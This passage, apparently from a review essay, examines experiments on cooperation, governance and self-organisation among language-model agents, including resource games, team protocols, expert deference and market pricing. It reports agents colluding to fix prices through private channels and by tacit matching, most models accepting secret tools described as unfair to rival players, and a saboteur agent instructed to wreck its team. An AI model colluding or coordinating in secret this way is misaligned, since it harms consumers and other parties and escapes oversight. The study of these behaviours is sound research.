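The result was less favourable in a ten-round public goods game where agents could pay to punish each other. With a multiplier of 1.6, communication raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the agents' tokens, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Agents that signalled good intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, so agents in a group that contributed nothing and punished nobody would each have earned 200. With or without communication, the average agent would have earned more by leaving with its tokens,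 had that been possible.

With a multiplier of 4, communication raised contributions from 55% to 100%. But in a group of four, that multiplier returns one token to an agent for each token it contributes. Agents therefore lose nothing by contributing, so this version tests coordination more than willingness to sacrifice.

### Governing a shared resource

Agents have more say over their institutions in simulations of a shared resource. Many of these simulations build on GovSim, which *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced. In its best-known version, agents share a lake and decide each month how many fish to catch. The remaining fish reproduce, but if the agents catch too many, the stock collapses. Agents can limit their catch or overfish, but they can't move to another lake.

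In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) let agents in a similar simulation propose rules in ordinary language and vote on them. Every agent received the winning rule but could still break it, and others could pay to punish those who did. Agents could also see how well some of their peers were doing and imitate them. To test what each of these added, the researchers removed one or both from communities running on three different models.

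Communities without voting or imitation lasted 16.2 rounds on average, out of a maximum of 50. Those with only imitation lasted 17.6 rounds, and those with only voting lasted 27.1. Agreeing on a rule seems to have helped more than copying successful neighbours, who may be successful because they overfish. The benefit of voting depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o communities lasted only 16.7 rounds, while those running on the other two models lasted 32.3.

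In this simulation, the experimenters decided there would be a common rule and gave each agent a selfish or altruistic starting belief. The agents then decided what the rule should be and whether to obey it.

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents voted for leaders instead. Four candidates each proposed a policy for the lake, and the other agents elected one of them in every cycle. The policy wasn't binding, so each agent still chose its own catch. Groups with elections caught 55.4% more fish in total and survived 128.6% longer than groups without leaders.

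Elections may not fully explain this. The candidates, who also fished, had assigned personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive. In a group of eight, half the members were candidates, and the altruistic and prosocial ones took small catches whether or not they won. The groups without leaders had no such members.

Results for fixed leaders also suggest that a leader's character matters a great deal. The table shows groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful, over at most six cycles.

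| Leadership | Total catch | Cycles survived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |

A designer who could reliably appoint a prosocial leader would have done better here without elections. In some other settings, elected leaders did as well or better. The voters usually chose candidates who wanted to preserve the lake, so elections at least protected groups from being stuck with a bad leader. But the agents couldn't choose to have no leader or nominate somebody else.

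*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) gave agents the widest choice of institutions. Five agents shared a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each had to obtain seven fish per round or draw on its savings. Any agent could propose a law, written as a short computer program. The harness tested the program, showed the agents what it would do, and enforced it if a majority voted in favour. Laws could limit catches, impose penalties, redistribute fish or expel a member. The agents could also pass no laws.

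When the lake could feed everyone, 52.5% of communities without laws and 75% of communities with laws survived without starvation. Each figure comes from only 40 runs, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for six tests. When the lake could feed only four of the five agents, almost no community avoided starvation, with or without laws.

The agents identified expelling a member as a way to save the rest, but they rarely approved it. Laws that would immediately expel a named member made up 16.9% of proposals, and only 1.6% of those laws passed. In a controlled test, Rehm showed agents different versions of one law from a run. They approved it in 8% of votes when it named somebody to expel immediately, and in 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a future crisis. Showing the voters the full program did not close this gap.

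Expulsion is nearly the opposite of an exit option, because the group decides who leaves and the expelled agent gets no outside payoff. Giving the community a reserve of 100 fish helped more than the power to expel. In the scarce lake, the reserve raised the share of communities that survived without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful communities kept all five members.

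Agents' willingness to leave was also very sensitive to wording. They approved their own removal in 2.5% to 91% of votes, depending on one added sentence. An experimenter who tried only one prompt could have concluded that the model was selfless or that it would never give up its place.

### Playing the game or recalling the answer

The audit in *The PIMMUR Principles* found that language models usually recognise strategic games from the instructions, so an agent that cooperates may only be repeating a familiar answer.

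Most of the experiments above are open to this objection. Madmoun and Lahlou's prompt named the stag hunt. Tonini and Galke called the moves "action_a" and "action_b", but kept the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from Robert Axelrod's famous prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Tewolde and colleagues suspect their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or because it is common in training data. Gupta and colleagues went furthest in avoiding the problem by withholding the formulas that link actions to payoffs, so agents had to learn from experience how much fishing the lake could support.

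Another approach changes the incentives until the familiar answer is wrong. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does this with a game based on climate change. Six agents start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total at least 120, they keep whatever they have left; otherwise, they lose it all with probability p.

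If the agents split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average. A group that wants the highest expected payoff should therefore contribute nothing when p is below 0.5 and reach the target when p is above it. At p = 0, missing the target carries no risk, so contributing only lowers the agents' payoffs.

The agents could not leave the game, but they could contribute nothing. Four of the five models still contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and the fifth, Grok 4.20, usually contributed far more. The table shows what the agents contributed at zero risk, first with the original prompt and then with a neutral prompt that also included a statement that only the agent's own payoff mattered.

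| Model | Original prompt | Own payoff stated as the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

Making the wording neutral and removing the game's name made little difference on their own. The original prompt never stated a goal, so some agents may reasonably have assumed they were supposed to reach the target. But even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly adjusted its contributions to the level of risk, giving 7.7 units at p = 0.1 and 20.1 at p = 0.9. Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20 at both levels. A very cautious player might do the same, since it would give up a lot to avoid any chance of losing everything.

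The experimenters put single agents in groups with five scripted players, who either never contributed or always contributed the maximum. Qwen and Grok kept contributing substantial amounts after the target was already safe or out of reach. Caution can't explain these contributions, because they could no longer affect the outcome. Poor arithmetic may explain some of them, since the prompt didn't display the running total.

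The models seem to have contributed a fair share by default. They weren't simply reciting the textbook solution, which at low risk would have been to contribute nothing. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna usually answered correctly when the experimenters asked them separately which strategy had the higher payoff, but they hardly changed how they played. The objection is therefore partly right, because an agent that is free to refuse can still cooperate out of habit, without weighing what cooperation achieves.

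The optional public goods game would allow a similar test of exit by varying the outside payoff. If an agent gained 2.5 points by leaving, it would do better than even a lone defector, who can earn 2.4, so an agent that wanted the most points should always leave. If it lost 1 point by leaving, it would do worse than even a lone contributor, who receives −0.4, so it should always stay. An agent that made the same choice in both versions would not be responding to the payoffs, even if it looked cooperative.

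## Teams with a common task and no imposed organisation

In the lake simulations, agents could vote on rules, but each still had its own catch to consider. A self-organising team has a common task and divides the work itself. If the builder hasn't decided who does which part, whose opinion counts when members disagree, and who repairs work that doesn't fit together, the agents have to decide while they work.

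Even in the least restrictive experiments, the experimenters decided when agents act, what they can see of each other's work, or how the team reaches a final answer. These rules explain much of why some self-organising teams do well and others badly.

### Four ways to divide the work

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared protocols that give agents different amounts of control over their roles. The tasks were artificial business problems, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system, or handling a dispute between its chief executive, finance chief and lawyers. The four main protocols work as follows:

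- Under Coordinator, one agent reads the task and assigns every other agent a role and a phase of the work. The others then work at the same time. With N agents, this takes N + 1 calls to the model.
- Under Sequential, the agents act in a fixed order. Each one reads the finished work of all the agents before it, picks its own role, and either contributes or abstains. This takes N calls, one after another.
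- Under Broadcast, all agents announce at the same time which role they intend to take. They then read the announcements and, again at the same time, make their final decisions. This takes 2N calls.
- Under Shared, agents can look up which roles everyone took on earlier tasks, but they all choose and work at once, without seeing what the others are doing on the current task. This takes N calls.

A separate model graded each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for practical use. The quality score is the sum of the four grades divided by 16, so it runs from 0.25 to 1. The table shows the results of a pilot on harder tasks, with teams of eight agents running on OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-mini.

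| Protocol | Who picks the roles | What agents see of the others' current work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Each agent | Finished work of all predecessors | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | One agent | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | Each agent | Announced intentions | 0.510 |
| Shared | Each agent | Nothing | 0.503 |

Sequential scored 44% higher than Shared, which corresponds to an average grade of 2.9 instead of 2.0. In a later test with 16 agents, Sequential also beat Coordinator with all three models that Dochkina tried. Sequential scored 0.875 to Coordinator's 0.767 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.829 to 0.738 with DeepSeek v3.2, and 0.800 to 0.713 with GLM-5.

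Teams of eight agents invented 5,006 different role names over the experiments, and 16 Claude agents used 115 in ten tasks. The protocol required a contributing agent to pick a role, so having roles was part of the design and only their content was emergent. A new name isn't necessarily a new function, since two agents with different names may do much the same work.

Agents could also decline to contribute, an option few experiments offer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 only 0.8%. In teams of 256 agents, about 45% ended up idle. Dochkina interprets abstention as a sign that a model can judge its own competence. But agents may often abstain simply because they are near the end of a long queue and the others have already finished the job.

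Weaker models seemed to do worse when left to organise themselves. In a separate test, teams of eight agents either had fixed roles or organised themselves. Self-organisation raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. Dochkina concludes that self-organisation helps only above a certain level of capability, and that builders with a good enough model should give agents a mission and a protocol but no roles.

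### Free roles or visible work?

The capability threshold is doubtful. GLM-5 falls below it in the test of free and fixed roles, but it scored 12% higher under Sequential than under Coordinator, and Dochkina counts it among the strong models in that comparison. GPT-4.1-mini gained 13% in the pilot. The reversal in the roles test may therefore be due more to the free-form protocol used there than to the model.

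Dochkina also cites Claude Sonnet 4.6's rise from 0.689 in an experiment with fixed structures to 0.875 under Sequential as evidence that strong models benefit from freedom. But DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 0.978 to 0.829 between the same two experiments. The experiments also differed in team size and tasks, so neither change is good evidence about the effect of freedom.

The claim that free roles made Sequential successful is harder to assess, because its agents also act one at a time and read what their predecessors have finished. None of the four protocols assigns roles and also lets each agent read its predecessors' finished work, as a pipeline like MetaGPT does. Dochkina explains Sequential's success by arguing that finished work is more reliable information than an intention, an old record or somebody else's plan. If that is right, a team with assigned roles might have done just as well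 working in the same order.

There is independent evidence that seeing finished work matters. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents separate requests that affected the same code. In a simplified example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalisation, another wants it in descending order, and both agents rewrite the same line. A run succeeds only if the combined code satisfies both requests. The table shows success rates for Claude Opus 4.8.

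| | Requests that conflict in the code | Requests that must share an interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, told that a peer exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, with free messaging | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messaging and the other's request | 56% | 83% |

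Neither agent had an assigned role in any of these conditions, so roles can't explain the differences. Taking turns used about as many tokens as working at the same time. Six set-ups with open-weight models showed the same pattern: average success on conflicting requests rose from 19% to 60% when the agents took turns.

In the bottom row, agents that worked at the same time did about as well as agents that took turns, provided that each knew exactly what the other had to achieve. This adds to Dochkina's explanation, since finished work may help mainly by showing an agent what the other had to achieve.

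The way earlier work is presented can also affect whether an agent keeps it. When the second agent saw only the current code, it overwrote much of its predecessor's work in 15% of handovers. Showing it a history of the predecessor's edits as well raised this to 30%. Mediratta and colleagues infer from the transcripts that agents often treated edits with a known author as mistaken attempts at their own task, but sometimes built on the same code when it looked like part of the existing program.

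These agents had separate tasks, and there were only two of them. Dochkina acknowledges that taking turns becomes very slow in large teams, because the last of 100 agents has to wait for the other 99.

### Why agents that choose at once collide

Broadcast and Shared probably did badly because their agents all chose at the same time. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, call the problem the "symmetry trap". Suppose N agents choose independently among K options, and all have the same probability of picking any given option. The chance that they all pick different options is then at most

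(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

Agents that choose roles independently have the best chance of all picking different ones when every role is equally likely to be chosen. With eight agents and 20 roles, that chance is about 20%, so at least two agents will pick the same role in about four out of five attempts. The chance is lower still if the agents favour the same role, as copies of one model usually do.

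In one test, two copies of a model had to collect eight balls, and an agent could take a ball only if the other hadn't picked the same one. With randomness in the model's output turned off, the pair never completed the task. They picked the same ball, noticed the collision, and both switched to the same new ball. Labelling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference, because nothing connected the labels to particular balls. Broadcasting intentions has a similar weakness, since agents that notice a clash may all change their minds in the same way.

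Predicting each other helped, but teams whose members tried it still succeeded in only 71.1% of all tests in this environment. Yuan and colleagues raised this to 99.6% with a prompt that told each agent to work out a division of labour for the whole team and take the part that matched its label. The agents worked out the division themselves, but the solution still needed a designed difference between them and a designed way of using it. A fixed order also distinguishes the agents, which may be another reason Sequential succeeded.

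Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes many cases of agents making identical choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents that had to build something impressive could talk to each other, but over half chose one of two projects, a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Those with similar projects then failed in similar ways. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents talked, settled on the same strategy, and all defected at once.

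The 18 agents chose the same name without influencing each other, which an observer could easily mistake for coordination. The duplication was a nuisance. Anthropic expects agents with different histories and models to conform less, but still more than people do.

### What happens when roles disappear

In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) tested roles more directly by removing them from a three-agent team while keeping the speaking order, budget and model the same. The original team had a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer, and solved competition mathematics and science problems. Without roles, each agent received the same prompt, which told it to continue the work and give its current best answer.

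The three role-free agents mostly each tried to solve the entire problem, and they didn't invent a division of labour. The team's first answers were no less accurate than before. Dochkina's agents invented thousands of roles, but they were told to choose a role, while these agents were each asked for an answer. Whether agents specialise seems to depend partly on whether the builder requests a role or an answer.

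The teams did differ in how often they recovered from a wrong first answer. After such an answer, an evaluator that knew the correct one gave a hint only when the third agent had approved an answer for submission. The Reviewer often withheld approval, so its team received less feedback and recovered less often. When Yang and colleagues kept the roles but forced one team to submit an answer in every cycle, its recovery rate rose from 19.8% to 61.3%, similar to the role-free team's.

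The problem therefore came more from one agent's authority over submissions than from the division of labour. This result depends on a reliable evaluator that the team can consult without penalty. If a wrong submission carried a large penalty, a cautious Reviewer could help.

### When one member knows best

A team that argues about one answer must decide whom to believe, though it has no work to divide. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, using teams of four agents with no roles or leader. Each agent first answered alone. The team then held four rounds of discussion in random speaking order, after which each member gave a final answer and the majority answer became the team's. The experimenters therefore imposed the rounds and the vote, but no hierarchy or division of roles.

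One set of tasks comes from research on human groups. In NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, teams rank 15 items by how useful they would be after an accident. In Student Body President, they rank four candidates. The experimenters either gave one agent the information that experts had used or divided it among all four agents. They measured error by adding up how many places each item was from its correct position. For example, an item that belongs first but that the team ranks third adds 2 to the error.

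The table shows average errors when one agent had all the expert information.

| | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Expert alone | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 25.1 | 25.4 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 31.8 | 30.6 | 21.4 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert hardly helped in the two survival tasks, even though the prompt told everyone to adopt the expert's ranking and change it only for a clear reason. Earlier research had found that human groups match their expert once they know who it is. Discussion itself did not cause the errors, since four experts did about as well as one (last column).

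In the transcripts, the agents appear to compromise too much. In one moon discussion, other members wanted to move a portable heater up the list. The expert objected that the crew would be on the sunlit side and that their spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent called these points valid and proposed putting the heater eighth as a compromise. In two of the three tasks, teams did worse when the non-experts compromised more and when the expert gave way more. They did better when non-experts deferred. These are correlations, so they don't prove that compromise caused the errors.

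Compromise would hurt larger teams more because the expert's ranking counts for less in the average. Suppose an item belongs in 13th place, the expert puts it there, and every other member puts it 5th. Averaging would place the item 9th in a team of two, 7th in a team of four and 6th in a team of eight. Pappu and colleagues found that larger teams did fall further behind their expert. Averaging also limits the damage from a saboteur, and teams lost little when one member had the worst possible ranking and instructions to make the team fail.

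### How large is the loss?

The often-quoted loss of 41.1% comes from a different set of tasks, made up of five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. There the experimenters gave nobody special information. They combined different models and, for each question, counted as the expert a model that answered it correctly alone. The relative loss is

(E − T) / E

where T is the team's accuracy and E is the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, E was 47.5% and T was 28.0%, which gives 41.1%.

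| Test | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

The loss of up to 41.1% reported in the paper's summary comes from teams that weren't told who the expert was, although the summary says it occurs "even when explicitly told who the expert is". When the expert was named, teams lost 24% on Humanity's Last Exam and between 4% and 7% on the other tests.

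The ideal is also very demanding, because a member can be right by luck, particularly on multiple-choice questions, and then has no good argument to persuade the others. The uninformed teams scored only one or two points below their best single model on four of the tests, which is a small gap when each test had 100 questions. On MATH-500, however, they scored 10.5 points below it.

When the experimenters named the expert, teams beat the best single model on four of the five tests. The comparison favoured the teams, because the experimenters used the correct answers to decide whom to name. Even so, the result weakens the conclusion that teams mainly fail to use expertise they have already identified. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, naming the expert closed more than half of the gap to the ideal. On GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, the only change to the prompt was an added sentence identifying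 the relative expert. So much of the difficulty on these tests was in working out who was right.

In one variation, agents could abstain from any round if they had nothing to add, which did no obvious harm. Without a named expert, these teams scored 71% on MATH-500, compared with 63% for the ordinary teams, and were within three points of them on the other tests.

### When everyone knows something different

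Teams can also fail because no member has enough information alone. Psychologists test this with "hidden profiles". Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of candidate A, and each also knows one point in favour of B that the others don't. Each agent therefore knows more points for A than for B, although the team as a whole has four for B and only three for A.

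*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapted this method to language models. It compares a single agent that has all the facts with a group that has to pool them. If the single agent succeeds and the group doesn't, the problem lies in the interaction and not in the reasoning required.

Anthropic ran such a test with groups of four that discussed two options and then voted. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models chose it 17% to 36% of the time, although single agents with all the facts came close to 100%. Random voting would have achieved about 50%. After discussion, most of the weaker groups still chose the option that the shared facts favoured.

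The remedy for this problem is partly the opposite of the remedy for excessive compromise. In a hidden-profile task, agents need to take seriously an unusual fact that only one member knows, whereas in a survival ranking they need to ignore poorly supported opinions. In both cases the group needs to weigh the reasons for a view instead of the number of members who hold it. In Student Body President, telling the agents who knew what reduced the excess error from 66% to 17% when the information was divided among all four of them.

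### Large teams looking for software flaws

Anthropic also tested much larger teams on a task that agents can easily do in parallel. It gave 45 agents their own computers, a shared forum, and the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The prompt asked them to review each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The agents chose where to look. Some built tools, and some specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

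Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws, while independent agents without a forum found 21. The team used more tokens (27 million, compared with 6.5 million), but it still found about 10 flaws per million tokens, compared with about 3 for the independent agents.

The experimenters had also told each independent agent which part of the core code to search, while the team could search anywhere. Roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in flaws found per token. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the two methods together found more than either did alone.

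The experiment shows that agents can make good use of the freedom to choose where to search. It provides little evidence that talking to each other helped, because the independent agents lacked both the forum and this freedom. A third group that could search anywhere but had no forum would separate the two effects.

### Large teams building a game

Agents building one program depend on each other's results, unlike agents looking for flaws, and Anthropic's teams struggled with this kind of task. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game using a shared repository and a forum. One prompt told them to form teams and work together. Another specified which teams to form, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers. A third appointed one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

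The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad. They didn't run at a speed suitable for people, and players could hardly understand the interface. The similar results are weak evidence that organisation doesn't matter, because the models may have been unable to design a good game under any organisation. Even the freest prompt told the agents to form teams, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done so without being told.

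The models did differ in how they worked together. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the common code) that agents merged. It also measured code sharing, which is how much of an agent's files others had written, on average, with more weight on files to which the agent contributed more. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent whose files contain only its own code scores 0.

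| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few in large teams | Agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very low |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, and both left most of them open. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. They had mostly learned to work separately, which would look like collaboration to someone who saw only the merged changes. Working separately can be a sensible way to organise a team, but it leaves no one to make the parts fit together.

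Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran into a similar problem. Its agents first claimed work through a shared file with locks, and twenty of them worked only as fast as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Removing the locks helped, but with no hierarchy the agents avoided difficult tasks, made small, safe changes, and didn't take responsibility for whole features. Cursor then divided the agents into planners and workers.

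Carlini's compiler team did better without a hierarchy. After nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost $20,000 in total, its compiler could build Linux. The agents benefited from a well-defined goal and from Carlini's help when they all got stuck on the same bug.

### Why the studies disagree

Dochkina's agents did best when they chose their own roles, while Mieczkowski and colleagues found that programming teams were slower and made more errors when they chose their own subtasks. One reason is that the parts of a program depend on each other more than the parts of a business plan do. A badly chosen role in a business plan produces a redundant paragraph, but an agent that overwrites another's function can break the entire program. The search for flaws and the game differ in the same way, and this difference also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that teams helped with financial analysis and hurt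 planning in Minecraft.

Dependence between subtasks can't fully explain the slowdown. In the programming experiment, self-assignment slowed teams the most on jobs whose subtasks were mostly independent. Teams with assigned subtasks could do those jobs almost entirely in parallel, while self-organising agents still had conflicts over who would do what. Independent subtasks are easy to divide only if the agents have a way to avoid choosing the same one.

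Seeing each other's work also helps agents, but it helps them divide a task much more than it helps them settle a disagreement. An agent that reads a half-finished plan can add what is missing. The agents in the expert study could read the whole discussion, but seeing four rival answers didn't show them which was right.

The choice of model also makes comparisons harder. The survival rankings used GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from 2024, and the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models on hidden profiles suggests that newer models might do much better. But progress is uneven, and the success rate of Claude Opus 4.8, a far newer model, still fell from 62% to 16% when two unaware agents had to make conflicting changes at the same time.

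Finally, the studies use different baselines. Dochkina compares teams with each other and doesn't test whether a single agent would have done better. *CooperBench* (2026) does test this for programming, and found that pairs of agents succeeded in 25% of cases, about half the rate of one agent that built both features. The same result can look good or bad depending on the baseline. On Humanity's Last Exam, the uninformed team scored 28.0%, which was far above its average member's 17.6%, slightly below its best member's 29.0%, and 41% below the ideal.

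## Agents with separate goals in a shared environment

In everyday use, agents often have no common task. One agent updates a company's prices, another edits its code, and they interact with other agents only because they use the same files, market or queue. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, expect such interactions to become more common as companies' customers, partners and suppliers deploy their own agents.

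A shared environment where agents have separate goals tests voluntary cooperation better than a team task does, because helping others doesn't raise an agent's own score. Suppose two agents add different features to one program, and each gets credit only for its own. If one spends ten minutes fixing a bug for the other, it loses time on its own feature and gets no credit for the fix. If it helps anyway, that may be only because training made helping a habit or because the other agent might return the favour.

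The agents are also still partly forced to interact, because they can't leave the shared resource, just as the three repair agents couldn't leave their repository. They can choose how to treat each other, but they affect each other whatever they choose. A seller that refuses to talk to its rivals, for example, still loses customers when they cut their prices, and it can't leave the market in return for a fixed payoff.

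### "Shall We Team Up"

In *Shall We Team Up*, an early study of this kind, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) put GPT-4 agents in three competitive situations. They called the agents' cooperation "spontaneous" if no instruction had asked for it. They also meant to exclude cooperation that came from prior knowledge or from a model's training to be agreeable, so the standard prompts avoided phrases like "you may cooperate" and "price war".

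In a guessing game, 24 players each picked a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the average won. Players who had talked beforehand picked more similar numbers. The researchers counted this as cooperation, because everyone wins if everyone picks the same number. Players told to cooperate all picked the same number after one round of talk, while players told to be uncooperative kept picking widely different numbers.

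This game is less competitive than it looks, since every winner got the full prize no matter how many there were. The players had to coordinate, but they had no reason to break an agreement, because a player who chose a slightly lower number would have won alone without earning more.

The second situation was a pricing game in which each of two firms could win customers by undercutting the other. The competitive price was 6, and the price that maximised the firms' joint profit was 8. Without communication, prices settled at about 7 after 400 rounds. Firms that could communicate began making agreements within 30 rounds, and their prices ended up near 8. When the researchers cut off communication after 400 rounds, prices fell to between 7 and 8.

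In the third situation, 100 agents had 50 rounds to escape from a room with three exits. An agent that tells others about an uncrowded exit may soon have to queue there, so sharing this information is close to voluntary help. Some agents did share it, but the benefit was tiny. Over five runs, all 500 agents escaped when they could talk, and 499 escaped when they couldn't. After 15 rounds, slightly fewer agents had escaped when they could talk than when they couldn't.

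The results also depended on the model. GPT-3.5 agents priced erratically even when they could talk, and Claude 3 Sonnet players tended to settle on several different numbers in the guessing game.

The prompts were neutral about cooperation, but the harness scheduled a time to talk, and the pricing prompt encouraged each firm to ask the other firm questions. The pricing prompt also instructed each firm to maximise its own profit. The agreements were emergent, although they came out of conversations that were part of the design.

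Wu and colleagues argue that the firms learned to collude during the game, since firms that already knew how to collude would have done so from the start. This argument isn't conclusive, because the firms didn't know how demand depended on price, and even firms that knew how to collude would have needed time to find the best price.

### Sellers that stop competing

Later experiments confirm that language models can keep prices high without instructions to collude. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on pricing games in which three to eight sellers paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One pointed out in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

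Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the sellers matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Anthropic also considers this collusion, but matching alone is weak evidence because sellers of identical goods would also charge the same price under perfect competition. Anthropic doesn't report how far the matched price was above the competitive one, which matters more.

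Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, measured it in a market with four sellers that couldn't communicate. If π is the sellers' average profit, the collusion index is

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π_N is the profit at the competitive price and π_M is the profit at the price a monopolist would choose. These profits were about 0.08 and 0.20 per seller, at prices of 1.33 and 2.05. Keeping prices high required restraint, since a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34 and leave each of them with 0.08.

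Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies, set each to reason as little as possible, and ran every market 20 times for 200 rounds. When all four sellers ran on the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none of it because their prices drifted above even the monopoly price and never settled. High prices can therefore come from poor pricing as well as from collusion.

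Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Within mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini opened with the highest prices and kept them high, while its rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the customers. Once a market had settled, Gemini cut its price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five, so the other sellers were in effect free riding on its high prices.

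Other differences between sellers do weaken collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1 agents whose prompts told them to maximise profit over either a longer period (patient sellers) or a shorter one (short-sighted sellers). Two patient sellers raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase was 10% if one of them was short-sighted instead, and 7% if one had less data about its rival's past prices. With more patient sellers, prices were 36% above the competitive level for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five.

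This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding of collusion among up to eight sellers. The private channel may explain part of the difference, since sellers that can talk don't have to infer each other's intentions from prices. Anthropic also used different models and a different market.

A builder can affect the outcome without mentioning rivals. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of connecting a model to a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the raw history of all prices and set one price each round could keep prices high. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents instead received a summary of their own profits and only occasionally chose a range of prices and their probabilities. A company could easily choose the second method just because it requires fewer calls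 to the model.

The sellers in these experiments were free to undercut each other at any time. But the experimenters gave them the goal of profit and decided what they could see, and both choices affected whether they colluded to keep prices high.

### Offering agents a secret alliance

A stricter test of agents' willingness to collude is to offer them a means of collusion that they can refuse. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) did this in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, using two four-player games, one about bluffing and one about harvesting apples while keeping a river clean. An agent could accept or refuse either a secret channel or secret strategic hints. If it accepted, it chose a partner, who could also refuse. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players, and refusing carried no penalty.

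Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused, but they often accepted when the offer didn't mention unfairness. Without that wording, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same sensitivity to wording.

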